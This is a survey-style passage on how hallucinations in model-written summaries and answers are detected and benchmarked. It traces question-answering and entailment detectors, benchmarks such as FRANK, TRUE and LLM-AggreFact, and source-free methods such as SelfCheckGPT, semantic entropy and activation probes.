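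FEQA is similar, except that it takes the selected phrase as the summary's answer and queries only the article. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions generated from the article, to check whether the summary covers the important points, and combined them with the questions generated from the summary into one score. This makes it a broader measure of quality but a slightly worse detector of hallucination. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the full score had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.47 for the part based only on the summary's questions.

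### Why the reported correlations disagree

Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between QAGS and human judgements. In the same year, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 for their own question-answering score.

| Study | Summaries | Question answering | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (QAGS) | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.55 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues (QAGS) | XSum | 0.17 | not reported |
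| Durmus and colleagues (FEQA) | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Durmus and colleagues (FEQA) | XSum | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Scialom and colleagues (QuestEval) | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | not reported |
| Scialom and colleagues (QuestEval) | XSum | 0.29 | not reported |
| Maynez and colleagues | XSum | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Maynez and colleagues used Spearman's correlation. The other figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

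Most of the gap between 0.55 and 0.04 comes from the choice of dataset. XSum summaries reword their articles heavily and add many details, and QAGS scored only 0.17 on them. That figure rests on 239 summaries, so sampling error alone could shift it by about 0.13 in either direction.

Wang and colleagues also made the XSum task easier by restoring each article's missing opening sentence before scoring the summaries. Both people and QAGS had struggled with facts, such as first names, that appeared only in that sentence. Maynez and colleagues used the articles without it, so a true first name could count as unsupported.

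Maynez and colleagues' program also generated fewer questions, with 2,884 for 2,000 system summaries, or about 1.4 each, compared with 20 each for QAGS. This probably matters less on XSum, since cutting QAGS to five questions lowered its correlation there only from 0.17 to 0.16. Nobody tested QAGS with one or two questions, or without the restored sentence, so exactly how much each difference contributed is unknown.

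The entailment results are just as inconsistent. Durmus and colleagues found almost no correlation using ESIM, an older model, while Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 using a large version of BERT. Neither study shows that one approach is better in general, because a weak component can make either approach fail.

QAGS's high score also did not carry over to other CNN and Daily Mail summaries. When Scialom and colleagues ran their own implementation on a larger collection, its correlation with consistency was only 0.20. Alex Wang, the lead author of the QAGS paper, also co-wrote Scialom's paper, which makes a faulty implementation less likely.

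In an error analysis of QAGS, Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions about XSum summaries, along with the answers. The answering model got 32.5% of the questions wrong when it answered from the article, but only 1.75% when it answered from the summary. Such mistakes can lower the score of a faithful summary. Using a model that did better on a standard question-answering test did not consistently help.

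Question-based detectors are also slow. On the same hardware, Laban and colleagues' SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute, compared with 34 for FEQA and 23 for QuestEval. FactCC processed 13,900 because it makes only one pass over the article and summary. FEQA's balanced accuracy on the pooled test set was 58.7%, FactCC's was 62.8% and QuestEval's was 69.4%, all below SummaC's. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarisation in less-resourced languages, still describes the question-based detectors QAGS and QuestEval.

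### Artificial errors and real ones

FactCC depends on the assumption that a classifier trained on artificial errors will recognise real ones. Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested this in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, first examining what kinds of errors summarisers made. On XSum, about 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. FactCC's rules can hardly produce such errors because they take replacement names and numbers from the same article.

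On the CNN and Daily Mail data, most errors were intrinsic. Summarisers often misrepresented an event when they shortened or merged sentences, as with the world's oldest person. These errors are closer to what FactCC's rules produce, although the rules usually change a single word or name.

Goyal and Durrett then trained three kinds of classifier on artificial errors made with FactCC's rules. They also used a paraphrasing model to rewrite reference summaries, taking its tenth-best output as the false version because it was more likely to contain mistakes. They made separate training sets for each news dataset. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the classifiers.

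| Training data | New artificial errors | Real CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| Human labels for XSum | not tested | 56% (best classifier) | 66–79% |

The classifiers detected new artificial errors almost perfectly. They were moderately good at detecting real errors in the CNN and Daily Mail data, but hardly better than chance on XSum. Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern for FactCC itself, which scored 75.9% on its own test set and 57.6% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled.

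The XSum training sets were also flawed because the method treated XSum's unreliable reference summaries as correct. Many of the examples labelled correct therefore contained the kind of unsupported detail that the classifier was supposed to flag.

Classifiers trained on 2,000 human labels did much better on XSum than those trained on tens of thousands of artificial examples. Classifiers trained on human labels also did about as well on a system's summaries when the training data included none from that system. But they did not transfer between datasets, and the best classifier trained on XSum labels scored only 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

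Knowing which words were wrong also helped. On XSum, a classifier trained only on a label for the whole summary reached 65.6%, while one that judged each grammatical link between two words reached 78.7%. This approach suits the error about the world's oldest person, where every word appears in the article but the link between "died" and the date is false.

Goyal and Durrett used this imperfect classifier to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then trained BART to ignore them. On 50 test articles, the average share of annotators who judged a summary factual rose from 37.4% to 46.5%.

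### More realistic training data

One response to these failures was to keep artificial errors but make them more varied and natural. Falsesum, a program by Utama and colleagues, removes phrases from a reference summary and trains a language model to fill the gaps from a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary. To produce a false summary, it takes the correct phrases off the list, so the model has to fill the gaps with others. In one example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges".

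For extrinsic errors, the program also leaves the correct phrases off the list during training, so the model learns to invent plausible ones. For example, a sentence about a group pressing for action at a climate conference became one about its plans to limit emissions.

Utama and colleagues added 100,000 Falsesum examples to MNLI and trained a classifier on both. Its average score on four test sets was 74.2%, compared with 69.0% when they added FactCC examples instead. But most of the test summaries came from CNN and Daily Mail articles, the same source as Falsesum's training data.

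When the team checked 200 summaries that Falsesum had labelled false, only 86% of those meant to have intrinsic errors and 81% of those meant to have extrinsic errors were inconsistent with the article. The rest were mislabelled, sometimes because the model had reproduced the original phrase or produced one that meant the same thing.

A classifier trained to spot false summaries without seeing the article was right 82% of the time on FactCC's data and 69% on Falsesum's, where guessing would give about 50%. The artificial errors therefore left clues in the wording, such as bad grammar, which a detector could learn instead of checking the facts. Falsesum reduced this problem, but it returned with the artificial errors in HaluEval.

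In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) collected errors from model-written summaries instead of planting them. They trained five versions of the T5 language model, from small to very large, to summarise articles. They then had FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This produced about 1.4 million examples, of which 34% were labelled inconsistent. The share was 68% for the smallest summariser and 14% for the largest.

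Experts agreed with 89 of the 100 labels they checked. FLAN-PaLM rarely labelled a consistent summary inconsistent, but it missed 17% of the inconsistent ones. T5-11B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, nevertheless outperformed FLAN-PaLM after training on its labels. After training on ANLI, a difficult entailment dataset, T5-11B had an average AUROC of 0.83 on five test sets. Adding the TrueTeacher examples raised this to 0.88, compared with 0.85 for FLAN-PaLM.

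Gekhman and colleagues also compared the kinds of training data directly. They added 100,000 examples of each kind, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles, to ANLI and measured T5-11B's average AUROC.

| Added training data | CNN and Daily Mail tests | XSum tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| FactCC | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Falsesum | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Falsesum helped as much as TrueTeacher on the first group of tests but made results considerably worse on XSum. This supports Goyal and Durrett's warning that artificial errors may not transfer. However, TrueTeacher had one advantage in this comparison. Its summarisers were trained on XSum, so their summaries probably resembled those in the XSum tests, even though the articles came from elsewhere.

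Another experiment suggests that this resemblance can't explain the whole advantage. When FLAN-PaLM relabelled Falsesum's summaries, the average AUROC across the original five test sets rose from 0.81 to 0.85, close to TrueTeacher's 0.86. Training on real summaries with deliberately degraded labels also gave about 0.86. Correct labels alone or realistic summaries alone brought most of the improvement, and combining them added little more.

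## 2021 to 2024: pooling human labels into common test sets

By 2021 there were several detectors of unfaithful summaries but no good way to compare them. Kryściński and colleagues had measured FactCC's accuracy on 503 sentences they had labelled themselves, while Wang and colleagues had reported how well QAGS correlated with crowdworkers' judgements of 474 other summaries. Over the next three years, researchers collected the existing human labels, converted them to a common format and ran many detectors on the same outputs.

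### Ranking systems and checking single outputs

In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) objected to the common practice of testing detectors by whether their scores ranked summarisation systems as human judges did. A metric can rank systems perfectly and still be useless for checking a single output. For example, if three systems write ten summaries each, a metric that responds only to a system's style would give all ten summaries from a system the same score. It could still rank the three systems correctly, but it couldn't distinguish a system's accurate summaries from its inaccurate ones.

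| System | Faithful summaries | Unfaithful summaries | Metric's score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

The scores rank the systems correctly, and their correlation with the share of faithful summaries is 1. But every summary from system B scores 0.5, so the scores don't help someone who uses only that system find the five unfaithful ones.

Pooling all 30 summaries doesn't expose the problem either. There are 225 ways to pair a faithful summary with an unfaithful one. The metric scores the faithful one higher in 144 pairs and ties the two in 57, so AUROC is (144 + 57/2)/225, or 0.77. All of the advantage over chance comes from pairs in which different systems wrote the two summaries.

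Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found a similar pattern in real data. Scores from the question-based detector FEQA rose with human judgements of faithfulness across all their summaries, but the trend was almost flat among one system's summaries of a single dataset. They therefore reported partial correlations, which remove the differences between systems and between datasets before comparing scores with judgements, and which would leave nothing to compare in the toy example.

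### FRANK: seven kinds of error

FRANK contains 2,250 summaries of 500 news articles. Five systems summarised the 250 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail data, and four systems summarised the 250 from XSum. Three crowdworkers judged each summary sentence and assigned any error to one of seven types.

The examples below are adapted from Pagnoni and colleagues, who used a longer version of the Ebola text. The longer version adds that scientists sequenced the virus's DNA before running successful trials and thought a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready that year.

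| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | "The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019." |
| Entity | "The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019." |
| Circumstance | "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014." |
| Coreference | "They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
| Discourse link | "Scientists must complete trials, then sequence the virus's DNA." |
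| Out of article | "China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

The three crowdworkers who judged each sentence agreed more on whether it was wrong (kappa 0.58) than on the type of error (0.39, even among sentences that all three considered wrong). Their majority verdict agreed well with an expert's (kappa 0.86 on 201 items).

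All the detectors had low partial correlations with the human judgements.

| Metric | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DAE | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| QAGS | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FEQA | −0.01 | 0.02 |

DAE, a detector by Goyal and Durrett, checks each grammatical link between words. BERTScore did well partly because Pagnoni and colleagues used it to compare summaries with the article instead of with the reference summary. The figure for QAGS is far below the 0.55 that its developers reported on other CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

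Pagnoni and colleagues tested which errors each metric detected by leaving out one group of errors at a time and measuring how much the metric's correlation fell. FactCC was best at detecting the first three types in the table, where a single statement gets the event, the participants or the circumstances wrong. It was poor at detecting coreference and discourse-link errors, although its artificial training errors included swapped pronouns. DAE detected these best, while both question-based detectors tended to score summaries with these errors higher than those without. ROUGE-L and BERTScore mainly detected out-of-article errors, which are extrinsic hallucinations and often introduce new words.

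### The SummaC benchmark and the cost of a single label

Laban and colleagues built a benchmark, also called SummaC, to test their detector against others. It combines six datasets: FRANK, Polytope, SummEval, FactCC's test sentences, the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled (XSumFaith), and CoGenSumm, from Falke and colleagues' work on ranking summaries. The datasets used different labels, so Laban and colleagues converted each to a yes-or-no label.

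| Dataset | Original labels | Condition for "consistent" | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | Correct or incorrect, for ranking | Correct | 49.8% |
| XSumFaith | Hallucinated spans | No hallucination | 10.2% |
| Polytope | Eight error types, with severity | None of five "accuracy" errors | 6.6% |
| FactCC | Yes or no | Unchanged | 85.0% |
| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | All annotators give 5 | 90.6% |
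| FRANK | Error types for each sentence | Majority find no error | 33.2% |

The conversion discards information about how bad an error is and what type it is. In SummEval, a summary that gets a 4 from one annotator receives the same label as one that gets a 1 from every annotator. In XSumFaith, the new label does not distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations.

In Polytope, the conversion also mixed unfaithfulness with other faults. The five "accuracy" errors include omissions, so a summary that left out an important point could count as inconsistent even if the article supported everything in it. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) later reclassified summaries with only omissions, additions or duplications as consistent.

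Small differences in the counting rule can have large effects on the measured hallucination rate. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked a word in common, which gave a rate of about 77% across the whole collection. Honovich and colleagues used a majority vote on whether each summary contained any hallucination, and the rate rose to about 90%. Their rule also counts summaries in which two annotators marked different words and the third marked none.

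Laban and colleagues report that 90.6% of SummEval summaries are consistent, while Honovich and colleagues report 81.6%. Both say they labelled a summary consistent only if every annotator they counted gave it the top rating. Laban and colleagues' collection has only 100 more summaries, too few to explain the gap, so the teams probably combined the ratings differently in practice.

Because the base rates vary so much, Laban and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy. By ordinary accuracy, a detector that accepts every summary would score 90.6% on SummEval but 6.6% on Polytope. The trained version of the SummaC detector had the best average, 74.4%, but its scores ranged from 62.7% on Polytope to 89.5% on FactCC. Laban and colleagues had trained and tuned this version on FactCC's data, which probably helped it there. They also set a different threshold for each detector on each dataset,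 an advantage that users without labelled examples would not have.

### TRUE: one label across four tasks

Honovich and colleagues extended the approach beyond summaries with TRUE, which combines about 105,000 examples from 11 datasets. Each example is a pair of texts with a label for whether the first supports the second.

| Task | Datasets | Examples | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 5 | 5,245 | 10–82% |
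| Dialogue | 3 | 10,613 | 34–58% |
| Fact verification | 2 | 81,263 | 35–50% |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 8,000 | 44% |

The fact-verification datasets pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Honovich and colleagues counted a claim as inconsistent if the evidence either refuted it or was insufficient. The paraphrase dataset tests sensitivity to word order. In one pair, the source credits Tommy Lee as producer and Michael Beinhorn as drummer, and the second sentence swaps their roles. A text that omits part of its source can still be faithful without being a paraphrase, but most of the non-paraphrases in this dataset contradict the source.

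Honovich and colleagues argued for a yes-or-no label because most existing datasets had no finer labels in common, and because a program that filters out unfaithful text has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway. They measured AUROC on each dataset and averaged it over nine of them, leaving out the fact-verification datasets because one detector had been trained on that data.

Three detectors had the highest average AUROC: an entailment model with 11 billion parameters trained on the ANLI dataset (0.815), the simple version of SummaC (0.814) and the question-based detector Q² (0.807). The next best averaged 0.722. Averaging the three detectors' scores for each example raised AUROC to 0.860, which suggests that they made different mistakes. All three did worse when the source was longer than about 200 words.

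Some of the remaining errors were in the labels. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples that all three leading detectors got wrong and judged that 35 were mislabelled, compared with only 10 of 100 examples drawn at random. Label errors are thus concentrated in the hard cases that distinguish good detectors from each other, and a more accurate detector can lose points for disagreeing with a mistaken annotator.

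A smaller detector, *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), soon did better than the 11-billion-parameter model, averaging 0.848 on the same nine datasets with 435 million parameters. The researchers trained it on real outputs from summarisers and dialogue systems, along with paraphrase pairs. They had no human labels for the generated text, so they combined the predictions of three existing detectors into estimated labels and discarded the least certain ones.

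### Opinions and small talk

Dialogue contains many statements that no source could support, such as greetings, opinions and stories about oneself. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, faced this problem when they built BEGIN, a set of 12,288 replies from four dialogue systems. Each system received a passage to draw on and the previous turn of a conversation. Annotators sorted the replies into three categories:

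- **Fully attributable (23.5%)**: the passage supports everything in the reply.
- **Not attributable (70.1%)**: at least some of the reply has no support in the passage. One passage mentioned Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and the system replied that Starr created Pokémon and Carlin directed it.
- **Generic (6.4%)**: the reply is too vague to convey information, such as "I don't know about that".

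Dziri and colleagues added the generic category because they didn't want detectors to penalise an admission of ignorance as heavily as a false statement. But they told annotators to treat personal stories and opinions as unsupported information, so a reply that correctly describes a film and adds "I loved it" belongs in the same category as one that names a made-up director. They had also tried to distinguish contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries too hard to define.

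Most of the metrics tested relied heavily on words shared between the reply and the passage. Unattributable replies that copied long phrases from the passage scored higher on average than attributable replies that paraphrased it. Many metrics also gave generic replies lower scores than unattributable ones. The best classifier reached an average F1 of only 46% across the three categories.

TRUE, which includes an earlier version of BEGIN, does not treat small talk the same way throughout. Honovich and colleagues' definition excludes opinions and chit-chat from the facts that need support, but when they converted BEGIN's labels, they counted every generic sentence as inconsistent. In another dialogue dataset, DialFact, they used only replies that made factual claims. A detector that ignores greetings would therefore follow TRUE's definition but lose points on its BEGIN examples.

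This version of BEGIN was also unusually easy for simple methods. A count of shared words had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 on the other datasets, because the faithful replies shared far more words with their sources than the unfaithful ones did.

Personal remarks also caused errors in the best detectors. One reply began "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly explained that philately is the study of stamps. Honovich and colleagues analysed 62 dialogue replies and attributed errors on 10 of them to such remarks. They suggest removing the non-factual parts of a reply before checking it, though this would require another program to identify them.

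### AggreFact: old summarisers and new ones

Pooled benchmarks can also reward progress on errors that newer systems no longer make. Pagnoni and colleagues had found that, on CNN and Daily Mail articles, entailment-based detectors and QAGS worked better on summaries by older systems without pretraining. Tang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with AggreFact, which combines nine datasets and groups the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. Several of the team had built detectors that they were re-examining, including SummaC and DAE.

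The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. QAFactEval is a newer question-based detector, and the ChatGPT row is for ChatGPT prompted to give a yes-or-no verdict.

| Detector | Before Transformers | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC (trained) | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC (simple) | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
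| ChatGPT | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

Balanced accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average between the oldest and newest groups. Tang and colleagues attribute this to newer systems making subtler mistakes, whereas older ones made obvious errors such as repetition. Most of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries come from the oldest group, so an overall average mainly reflects performance on outdated systems. QAFactEval scores highest on that group but lowest of these five on the newest.

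The decline did not appear on XSum, where QAFactEval's score rose from 60.5% to 65.9%. Some of the newer summaries came from datasets with different annotators, so differences in labelling may explain part of the decline on CNN and Daily Mail.

Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that annotators had given opposite labels in two datasets. For 98 of them, the conflict was between FRANK and the labels of Maynez and colleagues. Tang and colleagues settled all 100 by their own judgement.

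### From a good ranking to a good decision

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks outputs within a dataset, but a user needs a threshold that works on new data. Suppose a detector scores how well a source supports each summary. In one dataset, every faithful summary scores 0.8 and every unfaithful one 0.6. In another, the scores are 0.4 and 0.2. AUROC is 1 in both. But a threshold of 0.7, which separates faithful from unfaithful summaries in the first dataset, would reject every summary in the second.

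Real detectors have this problem in a milder form. Tang and colleagues found that every detector's best threshold was higher on average for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for XSum summaries. When they allowed only one threshold per detector on summaries by the newest systems, the score of the trained version of SummaC on CNN and Daily Mail fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, and QuestEval scored highest, at 70.2%. The margins of error for these figures are three to four points.

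Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, examined the problem across nine of TRUE's datasets. For each dataset in turn, Opitz used the other eight to fit a curve that converts a detector's score s into a probability that the text is faithful:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bs)).

The detector accepted a text if p was above 0.5, and Opitz measured its accuracy on the dataset left out.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean accuracy |
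|---|---|---|
| ANLI entailment model | 0.815 | 74.0% |
| SummaC (simple) | 0.814 | 73.6% |
| Q² | 0.807 | 75.0% |
| BARTScore | 0.722 | 58.2% |
| BLEU | 0.665 | 56.6% |

Q² rises from third place to first, but it leads by only one percentage point, and it ties with the entailment model at 0.41 when Opitz uses kappa instead of accuracy. The drop for weaker metrics is more important. BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities, and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, rank texts better than chance on average but give poor decisions on unfamiliar data.

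BLEU's results on two datasets also show why accuracy can't simply replace AUROC. On SummEval, BLEU had an AUROC of 0.60 but an accuracy of only 18.5%. On the XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as guessing, but its accuracy was 89.8%. In TRUE's version of these datasets, 18.4% of the SummEval summaries and 89.8% of the XSum summaries are unfaithful. A detector that rejected every summary would have almost the same accuracy as BLEU on both, so BLEU's high accuracy on XSum reflects the base rate rather than any ability to detect hallucinations.

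Labelling examples from the intended application helps. When Opitz fitted the threshold on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest, the average kappa across 11 detectors rose from 0.24 to 0.31. That is still low, so a poor threshold was only part of the problem.

### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

The summarisers in these benchmarks were soon out of date, and Tang and colleagues called for test sets that researchers would keep updating with text from newer models. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced one such benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combines datasets from recent work on checking language models' output. It includes both summaries and answers based on retrieved passages. Each example has one or more documents, a claim, and a label for whether the documents support it.

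The paper also introduced a small detector, MiniCheck. GPT-4 generated its training data, using a structured procedure to produce realistic factual errors. The examples taught the detector to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences, which SummaC's sentence-by-sentence comparison handles badly. The best version has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. Cost matters because checking a long answer can require a separate call for each sentence.

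*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the launch post for the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, put Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a successor with 7 billion parameters, in first place, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck* reports a score of 77.4% for the model, compared with 71.8% for HHEM 2.1, a similar detector from Vectara. These results date from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, so they don't establish whether small detectors still outperform the leading models of late 2026.

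The leaderboard tests detectors without tuning a threshold for each dataset, which is closer to how people use them. But its labels apply to single claims rather than whole answers. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, independently of one another, and rejects any answer with a flagged claim, it will reject 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of fully faithful ten-claim answers.

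## 2023 onward: detecting hallucinated answers without a source

Every claim in LLM-AggreFact comes with documents to check it against, but chat model users often supply only a question, and the model answers from what it retained in training. An entailment model then has no premise, and a question-based detector has no article to query. The criterion also changes from faithfulness to a source to factual correctness.

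A program could check each claim by looking it up, but this requires a reliable database and a way to search it. It could also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, but companies that offer models online often return only the text. In 2023, researchers began looking for signs of error in how a model's answers vary and in its internal calculations.

### SelfCheckGPT: comparing a passage with other samples

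A language model usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model's answers should agree on facts it has learned well and differ where it is guessing. Their detector works as follows:

1. The model writes a passage.
2. The model receives the same prompt 20 more times and writes 20 further passages, called samples.
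3. For each sentence of the original passage, the detector scores every sample from 0 (supports the sentence) to 1 (does not), then averages the scores.
4. The average of the sentence scores is the score for the passage.

Here is a made-up example with four samples.

| Sentence | Samples that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "She was a British chemist." | 4 of 4 | 0.00 |
| "She was born in Leeds in 1931." | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
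| "She won the Davy Medal in 1974." | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| **Whole passage** | | **0.58** |

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages about people in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as having major inaccuracies, 33.1% as having minor ones, and 27.0% as accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement on whether a sentence was accurate had a kappa of 0.75.

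The five variants of SelfCheckGPT differ in how they compare a sentence with a sample. The table shows how well each variant ranked inaccurate sentences above accurate ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score 0.73, the base rate of inaccurate sentences. The last column gives the correlation between each variant's passage scores and the annotators' average ratings.

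| Variant | Comparison | Sentences | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks GPT-3.5 whether the sample supports the sentence | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| NLI | Estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Unigram | Looks for a word that is rare in the samples | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Question answering | Answers questions about the sentence from the sample | 0.84 | 0.61 |
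| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in the sample | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| *GPT-3's own probabilities* | *Uses the least probable word in the sentence, without samples* | *0.88* | *0.58* |

The best variants did clearly better than GPT-3's own probabilities, but the sentence scores are inflated because GPT-3 made so many errors. On a harder test, which counted only major inaccuracies and excluded passages that were wrong throughout, the Prompt variant scored 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a random ranking. The Prompt variant is also expensive, because it checks each sentence against 20 samples, which takes about 160 calls to GPT-3.5 for an average passage of eight sentences.

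As with SummaC, averaging the sentence scores can hide a single false sentence in a long passage.

The idea spread quickly. HaluEval, released the same year, used disagreement among ChatGPT's answers to select some of its queries.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the idea to questions with short answers. Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "2019" and "The FDA approved it in 2019" do. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy over the groups is

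H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose someone asks a model, without giving it a text, when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine. If all ten answers give the same year, there is one group with p = 1, and

H = −1 × ln 1 = 0.

If five answers say 2019, three say 2020 and two say 2018, then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

With ten answers, H is highest when no two agree, at ln 10, or about 2.30. A detector flags the question if H is above a chosen threshold.

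This calculation does not depend on which year is correct. The 5/3/2 split gives an H of 1.03 even though its largest group is correct, and ten answers of "2021" give the same H of 0 as ten answers of "2019".

This version treats every sampled answer equally. The full version, which weights answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them, performed about as well. Grouping is harder to get right. When some answers gave 1998 as the start of a television service and others gave 1 October 1998, the program put them in separate groups because the year does not entail the date. It therefore assigned high entropy to answers that were all correct.

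Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers, while entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69. Showing the model the other samples and then asking whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation and sometimes a wrong one. They say the method does not address errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. Their AUROC figures still count wrong answers of every kind, so in 2024 consistent errors weren't common enough in these tests to make the average score poor.

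### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) presents a probe called SAPLMA, which takes the 4,096 activations of one layer at the end of a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements labelled true or false, drawn from a set of 6,084 on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by replacing the correct value with one from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". SAPLMA does not change the language model or require further samples from it.

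Azaria and Mitchell always tested the probe on a topic left out of its training. With the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. On 245 statements that OPT had written itself, the layer that had reached 71% scored 60%, and even with a new threshold the best layer reached only 71%. When they asked GPT-4 whether each of these statements was true, it was right 84% of the time. As with the summary detectors, accuracy on artificial errors did not fully carry over to real ones.

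Probes also transfer poorly between models. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes trained on one model's activations on another's and found an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52, about chance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) partly addresses poor transfer between datasets by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This requires no correct answers for training and no repeated sampling once the probe is trained. These probes did better on unfamiliar datasets than probes trained on correctness. But even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would miss an error that the model always repeats.

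### Errors that repeat

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both depend on a model's wrong answers varying between samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that vary from those that don't. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested detectors on four models and two question sets, using either self-consistent or inconsistent errors as the wrong answers. The table shows the range of AUROC values.

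| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary between samples and so score as more likely to be wrong, which is how AUROC can fall below 0.5. The result for probes is more informative because probes also had more trouble with self-consistent errors, even though they don't measure agreement between samples.

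Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If the pattern continues, sampling will be unable to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

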